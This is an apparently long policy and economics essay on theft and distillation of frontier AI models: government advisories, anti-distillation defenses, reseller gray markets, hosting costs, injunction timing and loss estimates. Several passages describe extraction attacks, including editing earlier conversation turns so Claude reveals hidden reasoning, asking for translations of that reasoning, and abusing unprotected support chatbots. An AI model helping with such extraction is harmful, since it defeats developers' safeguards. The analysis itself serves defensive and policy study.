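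On September 8 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu). The agencies alleged that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

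The Chinese government has said more about the accusations than the companies have. Its embassy called the American focus on distillation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, and its foreign ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations", according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026). CNN asked DeepSeek and Alibaba for comment but reported no reply. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation that amounts to "IP theft". His wording leaves open when distillation counts as theft, and the sanctions bills before Congress would let the government punish distillers without a court deciding that question.

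### How good the evidence is

Anthropic's February statement is the most convincing because it explains how the company identified the users. Anthropic says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the identifications.

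The government advisory is longer but gives less reason to believe its details. The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until late September. DeepSeek updated V3 later that year, so the agencies might have the dates wrong but the main allegation right. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to use.

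Similarly, OpenAI described the method and the number of accounts used in the July campaign, but gave no technical evidence for its claim that people working for Moonshot were behind the main group of accounts.

Some distillation by Chinese researchers is undisputed because they have described it in their own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which AsiaOne carried. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material for smaller Qwen models. These projects are far smaller than the alleged campaigns and don't show that anyone used fake accounts.

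Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek, one of China's strongest developers, had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude in Anthropic's February figures. If DeepSeek had depended mainly on Claude's answers, it would presumably have collected more of them, though it may have relied more on other American models.

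### Blocking distillers

By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were making it much harder to extract hidden reasoning. Anthropic announced its measures on October 12.

Distillers had been editing the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude reveal reasoning it had already produced. Anthropic now blocks this on several recent models for business accounts created since August 31, and on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for all business accounts. On some models, it also prevents one account from reading another's reasoning, so a banned distiller can't simply move its saved conversations to another account.

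Automatic filters screen for other attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. They have caught requests for Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic says the filters block fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. It charges for blocked requests and restricts accounts that make repeated attempts. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

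Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that "early evidence" suggested these methods had cut the data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more specific claim, that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of reasoning. They may still have been collecting as many ordinary answers. Anthropic also can't count extraction it fails to recognize.

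According to figures OpenAI published in November, attacks in its internal tests extracted reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54.0 percent of the time on average, but from GPT-6.2 Astra only 0.2 percent of the time (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026)). This is a large improvement against the attacks OpenAI tried. It is weaker evidence of protection against methods nobody has found yet, and the method used in July had been new to OpenAI.

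Blocking distillers also costs money, because they are paying customers. Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away business amounting to trillions of tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million. Anthropic warned that distillers could switch to models with weaker protection unless other companies adopted similar defenses.

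### Whether stolen weights become more valuable

If outsiders can use the service's answers to build a model nearly as good, a theft does less additional harm to the developer. Suppose a new model would earn the developer $100 million a month in contested markets for a year. A distilled rival appears after four months and takes a tenth of sales from then on, costing the developer $80 million. If a thief instead sells an exact copy from the first day and takes the same tenth, the developer loses $120 million. The theft adds only $40 million to the loss, because the developer would have lost the other $80 million anyway.

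If the developer blocks distillation so well that the rival never appears, its loss without a theft falls to zero. A theft would then cost it the full $120 million. The developer is better off for having blocked distillation, but it now has three times as much to gain from protecting its weights.

The effect is probably somewhere in between. Chinese developers can improve their models through their own research and by distilling less protected models, so a near-equal model may appear even if nobody extracts any more of Claude's reasoning. But models called "near-equal" are often somewhat worse. Moonshot itself says that Kimi K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so customers who need the best model would have had a reason to pay for an exact copy.

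Better blocking could also create demand for transcripts produced by stolen weights, because a company that can no longer extract Claude's reasoning from the service might pay the thief for them. The thief would need only a few large buyers. If they were all in China and received the data on a disk, the sale would involve no Western customer, payment firm or cloud marketplace that could refuse it.

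The November 2026 chip rule would hardly limit this business. A Chinese thief can rent enough chips to run about two dozen copies of a large model without crossing the rule's threshold. If each copy produced 2,000 tokens a second, they would generate 32 billion tokens in about eight days, which matches the estimate above for all the exchanges in Anthropic's February accusation. A thief producing training data can also work slowly and stop when there is enough, which a mass-market service can't do.

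The buyers could then train their own student models and publish the weights, as several Chinese developers already do. If the students were good enough, the original developer would lose customers in the United States and Europe to models that contain none of its weights. It could try to sue the thief, but it might not know about the theft.

Transcripts from a stolen model would become less useful once the developer released a better model, so they will sell best while the stolen model is still among the strongest. To keep up, the thief would have to steal the new weights, while a distiller with working accounts can switch to the new model, as MiniMax allegedly did within a day.

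## Gray-market hosting and public release

A thief with a few large buyers can sell them training data, but earning money from ordinary users requires someone to run the stolen model for them. There are three ways to do this without satisfying careful buyers. A host outside the developer's legal reach can sell access. A reseller can offer "Claude" or "GPT" without revealing which model users get or where it runs. Or the thief can publish the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run the model.

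| Route | Who earns money | Whom a court or regulator can reach | Likely customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore host | The host, and the thief if the host pays for the file | Chip suppliers, card companies, the data center's owner, sometimes the web address | Small businesses in contested markets, and companies that American developers refuse to serve |
| Reseller that hides the model | The reseller and whoever supplies the answers | Card companies, and the cloud firms whose accounts it uses | Programmers, students and app makers looking for a low price |
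| Free publication | Any company that hosts the file, but not the leaker | Model repositories and large hosts | Companies that run their own models, and customers of small hosts |

A host in a country with slow courts still depends on companies elsewhere. An American company runs the registry for .com addresses, so an American court can seize the host's .com address, though the host can switch to a different ending within a day. Visa and Mastercard can stop card payments to the host, but they don't control Alipay or cryptocurrency.

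Losing a hosting company can do more damage. Mr. DeepFakes, a fake pornography site with more than 650,000 users, closed for good in May 2025 after one important supplier dropped it. But suppliers seem to rarely check what their customers do until someone complains. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit of 85 websites that use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery services to 62 of them, and Google handled sign-in for 53.

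### What it costs to run a large model

A model has to fit in the fast memory of the chips that run it. American developers keep the size of their best models secret, but the Chinese developer Z.AI designed its next flagship with roughly 3 trillion weights, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At one byte per weight, it would take up about 3 terabytes. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 11 chips. The model also needs memory for each conversation in progress, so a host would probably use two standard servers with eight chips each.

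Renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026. Sixteen of them would cost $115 an hour, or about $1 million a year.

The cost per token depends on how many people use the model at once. To produce each token, the chips have to read a large amount of weight data from memory, but one reading can serve many conversations. If a lone user gets 50 tokens a second, the host produces 180,000 tokens an hour at $639 per million. If 100 people use the model at once, each at that speed, the cost falls to $6.39 per million, which is close to RAND's older estimate of just under $5 for GPT-4.

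If the developer charges $10 per million tokens and the host charges $8, the host has to keep its chips about 80 percent busy, day and night, just to cover the cost of renting them. This is hard for a small seller whose customers are all in one time zone. A developer with customers in every time zone can spread the load and use idle chips for research. It also pays less per chip by renting or buying in bulk.

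Large operators can also run a model more efficiently. In early 2025 DeepSeek described running a model with 671 billion weights by splitting the work of generating answers across groups of 144 chips. Each eight-chip server produced about 14,800 tokens a second. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, that is about 30 cents per million tokens, not counting the cost of reading the questions. A stolen American model might be much larger and more expensive to run, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a thief with 16 chips couldn't use this method, even though DeepSeek has published much of the software for it.

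These costs rule out a cheap mass-market service run by a handful of criminals, but not one run by a competent cloud company, because the developer's price has to cover training as well as hosting. To replace $100 million a year of the developer's sales at $10 per million tokens, a host would have to produce 10 trillion tokens a year. That would take about 1,300 B300s at 80 percent utilization. Many cloud companies have that many chips, but a host of that size is hard to hide from its chip supplier.

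### Where a host would get the chips

Established Chinese developers would be the most capable hosts, but they are short of chips. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had planned to release its 3-trillion-weight model in November 2026. The model was delayed partly because American defenses against distillation improved, and the November 2026 chip rule could push the release into 2027.

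A Chinese developer that is short of chips would have to take some away from its own research to sell a stolen model to the public. But the shortage also makes stolen weights more attractive, because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips for months, while a company that already has the weights can start using them on 16 chips. The developer would therefore get the most from stolen weights by using them internally, for programming or to produce training data, and the shortage would do little to stop that.

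The United States has also begun to act against companies that may be supplying chips to China from South-East Asia. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department filed a rule adding seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The best known is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the stated reason was a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users. The rule does not accuse them of already diverting chips.

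Nobody has accused Megaspeed of hosting a stolen model, but its case gives some idea of how quickly the government could act against a host that did. The investigation began in 2024, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In May 2025 officials asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The government added Megaspeed entities to the export blacklist 17 months later. It did not need proof, but it took about two years, by which time a stolen model would be obsolete. Nvidia acted much sooner, so a developer with evidence against a host should probably write to the chip supplier first.

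One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will challenge the decision. The American and Singaporean investigations of Megaspeed continued after the listing (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). Singapore had earlier found no basis for prosecuting Megaspeed's former chief executive, and its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the chips had only passed through the country. A developer would probably face similar complications if a thief's host, chips and customers were in three different countries.

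For a thief outside China, chips may be getting easier to find. The rent for a B300 fell by 7 percent between the end of October and late November, and Asian data centers were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price might have fallen for other reasons, but a rule that stops Chinese companies from renting chips should leave more chips for everyone else.

### How China buys Claude

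Anthropic refuses to sell to China, yet Chinese programmers can buy Claude for less than Americans pay. They use "transfer stations," which Qian describes in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. A transfer station is a server outside China with access to many Claude accounts. The customer changes one setting in a programming tool so that requests go to this server instead of Anthropic's. The server forwards them to Anthropic through one of its accounts and sends back the answers. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

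The usual price is 1 yuan, about 14 cents, for usage that Anthropic sells for $1. Resellers can charge so little because many pay far less than the official price themselves. Some open many accounts to collect Anthropic's $5 of free credit. Others buy a $200 monthly subscription, which allows much more use than $200 would buy by the token, and divide it among several customers. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes a service called Poison Claude that hoarded $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud. Some resellers get their accounts with stolen credit cards. The software developer Willison (2026), summarizing an investigation by Matt Lenhard, adds that some send questions through companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots.

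Resellers can also cheat their customers. Qian describes operators who replace an expensive model with a cheap one or bill for more tokens than the customer used. They may also save customers' conversations and sell them as training data. Several Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit comes from selling this data, though nobody has shown how common the practice is.

There is no reliable estimate of the whole market's size. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude and other American models. A configuration error revealed that Poison Claude had nearly 900 active users. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) identified 17 unofficial services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers,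 most by authors in places such as China where the official services are restricted. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17, and four have since closed. These operations are small, but there could be a great many of them.

Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, relays reports that two large companies, Ant Group and ByteDance, also reached Claude indirectly, through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, engineers at several Chinese technology companies said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Free models have therefore not removed the demand for the best American ones, even in China, which produces most of the free models.

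This supports the argument that a thief would do little damage. In China, someone selling stolen Claude would have to compete with resellers who charge about 14 percent of the official price. If the official price is $10 per million tokens, resellers charge $1.40, while the thief in the earlier example pays $6.39 just to rent chips. A customer who leaves a reseller for the thief might save Anthropic money, because Anthropic pays to run the model for people using free credits.

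The thief would have some advantages over resellers, though. Anthropic can ban a reseller's accounts, but it can't cut off the thief's supply. A large company that wants billions of tokens and doesn't want its conversations sold might pay extra for a reliable supply. And if Anthropic shuts the resellers down, their customers will go to the thief.

### Stolen weights behind a reseller

A thief could supply resellers instead of competing with them. Resellers already have customers who pay for "Claude" without asking where it comes from. If a reseller started sending some of these customers' requests to a stolen copy of the model, the answers would look the same as before.

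Customers of these services are used to not knowing which model they get. Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services, asking each for eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers resembled those of a different model. Two services that claimed to offer GPT-5 seemed to be using a small free model from Zhipu. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through the unofficial ones.

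Some of these sellers also serve customers outside China. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 services that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price. The researchers sent every request from the United States, and they chose most of the services from those that had an English website and accepted credit cards or PayPal. Some of the services may have had the developers' permission. But the study shows that an unknown seller of cheap access to the best American models can find customers in a defended market and get paid through ordinary payment companies.

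Seven of the ten cheap services and two of the ten others gave noticeably worse answers than the official version of at least one of the two models. With so few services, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of the 35 combinations of service and model had switched between suspicious and normal. A test can't show which model a service is using, and a service that passes may later change models.

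This would make a theft harder to notice. If a reseller's "Claude" responds to Anthropic's planted trigger, Anthropic learns only that Claude wrote the answer, which the reseller might have bought through an ordinary account. To check, Anthropic could send the reseller a question that nobody else would ask and then search its own records for it. If Claude answers but the question never reached Anthropic, someone else is running the model. Amazon and Google also sell Claude, so they would need to check their records too. A reseller that mixes stolen and official answers would pass some of these checks, so Anthropic would have to repeat them many times.

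Analysts disagree about how much governments can do about resellers. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) argues that Washington already has the tools to pursue them. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argues that controls on named companies and countries can't keep up with a market full of subsidiaries and resellers. According to Qian, an operator that loses its accounts can be back in business within hours, which supports the Atlantic Council's view. But a reseller needs only one server and a supply of accounts, while someone hosting stolen weights needs racks of scarce chips. Blocking sanctions or a supplier's refusal to do business should therefore hurt the host much more than the reseller.

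### NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

NovelAI is a small company that sells subscriptions for AI-generated stories and images. In October 2022, days after the company launched an anime-style image generator, someone broke into its code repositories and posted the model on file-sharing networks. NovelAI confirmed the break-in but couldn't recall the copies. Hobbyists ran the model at home and blended it with others. Some of these blends, including Anything V3, became very popular, and commercial image websites offered them to their users. NovelAI stayed in business and released better models.

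When someone leaked Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, Meta sent copyright complaints to websites and got some copies and links removed, but the file kept circulating. Meta had never sold LLaMA, so it had no sales to lose. In July 2023, Meta released a better model, Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially for free, so there was little reason to sell the original.

Mistral barely tried to remove Miqu. Its chief executive described the leaked file as an old model and suggested on the download page that the uploader might credit Mistral. The file stayed on Hugging Face, and hobbyists built new models from it. A few small subscription services offered one of these, Midnight Miqu. Mistral launched a stronger model, Mistral Large, within a month of the leak.

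In all three cases, copies survived and the developer carried on. Small sellers used models derived from two of the leaked ones, but no major company openly built a business on any of the leaked files. This is mildly reassuring for developers, but only NovelAI lost a current product that it was selling, and it doesn't publish accounts that would show how many subscribers left.

### A leaked frontier model in 2026

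People could run the earlier models at home. NovelAI's model ran on a gaming PC, and volunteers soon compressed the smallest version of LLaMA enough to run on a laptop. Few people have 16 data-center chips, so hobbyists would have to rent them or use a hosting service to run a model that needs that many. That would reduce casual use and give courts fewer, larger targets.

The file's size wouldn't stop it from spreading. Three terabytes take less than three days to download at 100 megabits per second, and a data center could download them in under an hour.

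A public release of the stolen weights could hurt the developer more than a single secret host would. One host with a stolen model can charge $8 when the developer charges $10. If 30 hosts have the same weights, they will undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of running the model, as already happens with free models. The developer would still have to recover the cost of training, so it couldn't match that price for long.

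The large American clouds, which are the developers' business partners, would probably refuse to host the leaked weights. Smaller hosts might argue that the weights are no longer secret, and in a contested market they might win in court or never face a judge. Chinese companies could host the weights too. A government might treat such a leak as a security emergency and act faster than it did over Megaspeed, but no one knows what it could do about a file that thousands of people already had.

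The damage would also depend on how soon the developer could release something better, as Mistral did. A company with a stronger model nearly ready may lose only a few months of sales, but one that has just released its best model and has nothing to follow it for a year would be in serious trouble.

### Pirated software in China and the United States

The leaks provide no figures by country, but BSA, a software trade group, has estimated how much of the software installed on computers in different countries is unlicensed. In 2017 the share was 66 percent in China and 15 percent in the United States. It was 56 percent in India and 83 percent in Indonesia, both contested markets for AI developers. China's rate had fallen from 92 percent in 2003, so a country's habits can change, though slowly.

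These rates suggest that law and local custom greatly affect how many people use a stolen product. But BSA valued the unlicensed software in the United States at $8.6 billion, compared with $6.8 billion in China. A smaller share of American software was unlicensed, but Americans had far more software in total. An AI developer could likewise lose more money from a low rate of illegal use in the United States than from a high rate in Indonesia.

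BSA had an interest in making the problem look big. It valued unlicensed software at market prices, although many users would have chosen a free program rather than pay. Some of the American figure also came from companies that had bought a program and installed it on more computers than the license allowed, which is very different from buying stolen goods from a stranger.

The comparison with software piracy also fails because someone has to pay for chips every time a stolen AI model answers a question. A pirated copy of Photoshop costs nothing to run, so it can spread without anyone earning money from it. Piracy rates therefore probably overstate how widely people would use a stolen model, especially in poorer countries, where a host could not charge much more than its costs.

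Software companies reduced piracy partly by moving to subscriptions and keeping some features on their own servers, where pirates couldn't copy them. AI developers already sell nearly everything that way. This approach protects them against customers who want to copy the product, but not against a thief who has the weights and can run their own server.

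## An estimate of the loss, with numbers

A rough estimate of what a theft would cost the developer starts with a separate calculation for each market:

loss = *R* × *d* × (1 − *b*)

Here *R* is the developer's yearly revenue in the market, *d* is the share of that revenue a thief would divert if nothing stopped the sales, and *b* is the fraction of that diverted share that legal and commercial barriers would protect. The total loss is the sum of the losses in each market, plus the revenue lost to any price cuts on the sales the developer keeps.

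Nobody has measured *d* or *b*, because there is no public case of a thief selling a leading model in competition with its developer. The example below is therefore only an illustration, but it shows which assumptions matter most.

### A developer with $40 billion in revenue

Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, with 17 percent coming from contested markets (the top of the range estimated earlier for Anthropic) and 3 percent from closed markets through resellers. Without barriers, the thief would divert 20 percent of sales in every market.

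| Market | Revenue | Diverted without barriers | Share blocked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | $32 billion | $6.4 billion | 95% | $0.32 billion |
| Contested | $6.8 billion | $1.36 billion | 40% | $0.82 billion |
| Closed, through resellers | $1.2 billion | $0.24 billion | 0% | $0.24 billion |
| Total | $40 billion | $8 billion | | $1.38 billion |

The barriers reduce an $8 billion loss to about $1.4 billion, or 3.4 percent of revenue. Most of the remaining loss is in contested markets, even though they bring in about a fifth as much revenue as the defended ones.

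The total is still much more sensitive to the barriers in the defended markets. Each percentage-point drop in *b* there costs the developer $64 million, compared with $14 million in the contested markets. If *b* in the defended markets fell from 95 to about 87 percent, the developer would lose as much as if every barrier in the contested markets disappeared.

The example is about half the size of Anthropic's current business. Anthropic's recent sales, scaled up to a full year, come to $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). With the same percentages, Anthropic would lose about $2.8 billion.

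The 20 percent diversion is probably too high for a single secret host. At $10 per million tokens, and with the hosting costs worked out earlier, a thief would need about 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips to take $8 billion of sales, and about 17,000 to take even $1.4 billion. Nobody could hide an operation that big from the chip suppliers. Twenty percent is more plausible if the thief publishes the weights and dozens of companies host them, or if the thief is already a large AI company.

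### If nobody can prove the theft

If laundering reduces the share blocked in defended markets from 95 to 70 percent, the loss there rises to $1.92 billion and the total loss to about $3.0 billion.

But the 70 percent figure is an average of two very different outcomes. If the developer can show where the thief's model came from, the barriers work and the loss is $1.4 billion. If it can't, almost nothing in the defended markets stops the thief, and the loss is about $7.5 billion. With a 26 percent chance of the second outcome, the average loss is $3.0 billion. A developer planning for a theft should therefore prepare for a small loss or a very large one, since a loss near $3.0 billion is unlikely.

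### Price cuts and profit

A 5 percent price cut in the defended markets would cost the developer another $1.6 billion in the base case, more than all the sales it loses to the thief. The developer would be foolish to make that cut just to win back the $0.32 billion diverted there, but large customers could force it to.

A bank can credibly threaten to buy a laundered model that nobody has connected to a theft, or a student model trained on the stolen model's answers, but not a model that everyone knows is stolen. The developer is therefore most likely to cut prices where the barriers are weakest. If the barriers block only 70 percent and the developer also cuts its prices by 5 percent, it loses about $4.5 billion, or 11 percent of revenue.

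These losses are much larger relative to profit. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, writes that Anthropic was profitable in the third quarter on an adjusted basis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its adjusted operating margin at 11 percent. At that margin, the developer in the example would make an adjusted operating profit of $4.4 billion a year.

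If running costs are a third of the price, as in the earlier example, the $1.4 billion of lost sales reduces profit by about $0.9 billion, or a fifth. A price cut saves no running costs, because the developer still does all the work. Adding the 5 percent cut raises the lost profit to $2.5 billion, more than half of the year's total. A loss of 3 or 4 percent of revenue can therefore be a much larger share of profit.

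### How late an injunction arrives

The formula treats *b* as fixed, but a court order blocks no sales until a judge issues it, so the share it can block depends on how long the model keeps selling.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the dates on which the company retires its models. The Opus and Sonnet models released in 2025 and since retired were on sale for 12 to 14 months, but each was the newest of its kind for much less time. Judging by the earliest retirement dates on the list, which fall a year after release, Anthropic released a new Opus model every six to ten weeks between February and September 2026. Some customers switch to a new model at once, while others keep the old one because they have already built and tested a product with it. Nine months is a reasonable guess for how long a stolen model would sell well.

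A preliminary injunction is the main tool for stopping a seller before trial. Grimes (2018), in *Trade Secret Litigation Trends Reveal Important Timing and Budgetary Considerations*, reports figures from the legal data company Lex Machina, based on more than 9,800 cases. Courts took a median of 47 days to grant a preliminary injunction and 106 days to refuse one.

Even 47 days is slow for this industry. Suppose a thief had started selling Opus 4.7 on its release date in April 2026, and Anthropic had sued the same day. After 47 days, Opus 4.8 would have been out for five days.

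A case over stolen weights would probably take longer than the median case, which is more likely to involve a former employee and a customer list. The judge in WeRide's case against AllRide took about four months. The developer also has to discover the theft, find the seller and collect evidence before it can sue.

If the injunction arrives four months into a nine-month sales life, it can block at most 56 percent of sales, assuming they are steady. It may not arrive at all. According to LexisNexis, judges who ruled on preliminary injunctions in federal trade secret cases that ended in 2023 granted 58 percent of them. At that rate, a developer relying on the court alone can expect to block about a third of the diversion.

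The share of sales that come after the fourth month also depends on how sales change over time. It is only 31 percent if the thief's sales start high and fall steadily to zero as newer models appear, but 80 percent if the thief starts with no customers and gains them steadily. A thief who already has a large business is therefore harder to stop in time than a thief who has to build one.

The barriers would block 95 percent of the diversion over nine months only if customers and intermediaries refused about 89 percent of the thief's business during the first four months, before the injunction. They would have to refuse that much even if the injunction were certain to arrive and stopped every sale from then on. If nobody refused, the developer would lose $2.8 billion in the defended markets instead of $0.32 billion. Banks and defense contractors might refuse that quickly after a credible news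 story, but small companies and individuals probably wouldn't.

A temporary restraining order is faster. Courts took a median of six days to grant one, according to Lex Machina. If the judge hasn't heard from the defendant, the order normally lasts only 14 days, though the judge can extend it. It could still be very useful if the developer has good evidence ready, such as the seller's response to a planted trigger, and the defendant or host is within the court's reach.

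A full trial is too slow to protect sales. In federal cases that ended in 2023, the median time to trial was 986 days, according to LexisNexis. By then Anthropic would have retired the model and could hope only for damages.

### Investors can live with the loss

If a theft would cost a developer 3 percent of its revenue, or even 11 percent, the threat of theft is a poor reason not to train a model. An investor who expects a training run to earn twice its cost would still make a good profit after that loss. Film studios spend hundreds of millions of dollars making films that anyone can copy, and they stay in business because enough people pay.

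This partly answers Jordan's question about why anyone put $40 billion into OpenAI. Investors have since put much more money into AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. EconoTimes reports that the company has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, with about half due by the end of 2030. Investors who expected thieves to take most of the revenue would be unlikely to finance that, though they may have underestimated the risk.

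Commitments this large also make a developer more financially fragile, especially in a long price war. It has to pay for most of the computing capacity even if it lacks the customers to use it, so it may not save the full running cost of each sale it loses.

### A weaker reason to pay for security

The same small loss gives the developer less reason to prevent the theft. In 2002, the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published what became a standard model of how much a company should spend on information security. They found that a company should spend at most about 37 percent of the loss it expects, for two broad kinds of relationship between spending and risk. The limit doesn't hold for every relationship, but it is a useful guide.

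Suppose the developer in the example faces a 10 percent chance of theft each year. Without the barriers, its expected loss is $800 million a year, and it should spend at most about $290 million on preventing the theft. The barriers reduce the expected loss to $140 million and the spending limit to about $50 million. Better laws and more careful customers would therefore weaken the commercial case for spending on guarding the weights.

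The developer doesn't bear all the harm from a theft, because a thief can also use the model for cyberattacks or other crimes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that people with stolen weights would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to release their models safely. If a theft did $10 billion of harm to other people, the total expected loss would be $1.14 billion a year, and the limit would rise to about $420 million. A developer that counted only its own losses would stop at an eighth of that limit.

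The Council of Economic Advisers concluded in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that companies may rationally spend too little on cybersecurity because others bear part of the cost of an attack. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found similar grounds for concern about AI safety, but noted a lack of direct studies of safety spending in the AI market.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) mathematically analyzes a related problem, in which one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. A safer model means fewer costly accidents for the businesses, but the supplier gets only part of that benefit when it bargains over fees, so it may invest too little in safety. The analysis covers ordinary errors such as bad advice, and theft may work differently. The businesses at least benefit from the safety spending and can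 pay for some of it, while the victims of a stolen model may have no dealings with the developer.

The gap is probably widest for the most expensive security. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* argues that protection against the most capable states could take five years of research and a massive investment. Yet a developer may lose hardly any sales if a state steals its model for its army or spies. It would lose sales to criminals and commercial rivals, but much cheaper measures might stop them. A developer interested only in profit could reasonably buy only the cheaper measures and remain vulnerable to theft by states.

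Some developers are interested in more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. This duty gives its directors legal protection if they spend more on security than the formula justifies. But it doesn't require them to spend any particular amount, and under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce it, so the victims of a theft could not.

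### Reputation and regulation

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) treats the commercial loss as much more serious, arguing that theft can endanger a developer's whole business and erase potentially years of technological advantage. "Years" looks too long for a model already on sale, since free models are less than a year behind. But the formula counts only lost sales and lower prices, and a theft could hurt the developer in other ways.

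Customers might lose confidence in a company that couldn't protect its most valuable file. Zhou reports that Anthropic warns in its filing of reputational harm, regulatory action and lost business if it fails, or seems to fail, to keep foreign state actors away from its technology. In the example, losing 1 percent of defended revenue this way would cost as much as all the diversion in those markets. How likely this is depends partly on what else the thief took. The weights don't contain customers' stored files, but customers may reasonably suspect that a thief who got the weights could have got their files too.

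A government might respond to a theft by restricting the model. The Commerce Department's restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 show how abruptly a government can act. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), expected Anthropic and the administration to settle the dispute within 48 hours and then have another six weeks later. The developer in the example earns about $110 million a day, so within two weeks a suspension of its entire service would cost more than the thief's sales.

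The prospect of such losses gives the developer a commercial reason to spend more on security. But this incentive works only if customers and officials find out about the theft, and the developer can also reduce its losses by keeping the theft secret.

A required minimum level of security would not depend on discovery in the same way. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards raise investment, but very strict ones lower profits and might drive the supplier out of the market. A similar rule for weights would have to be strict enough to improve security without making it unprofitable to train models.

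### Theft of an unreleased model

A model that isn't yet on sale has no revenue, so the formula puts the loss from its theft at zero. This is the formula's worst failure, because an unreleased model may be the most valuable thing a developer has.

Banerjee argues that if the thief tries to sell the model, the developer can release it too and undersell the thief. The developer would then have to launch before it had finished testing, perhaps without enough chips to serve everyone who wanted the model. It would still have a good chance of keeping most of its customers.

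A rival that keeps the model private is more dangerous, because it could use the model to write code and run experiments, then sell a better model of its own. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. On that reading, a stolen internal model would give a rival the tool that Anthropic's future sales depend on.

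Anthropic's recent results suggest that customers respond quickly to better models elsewhere. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, then grew by 45 percent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others, though some people blame the summer.

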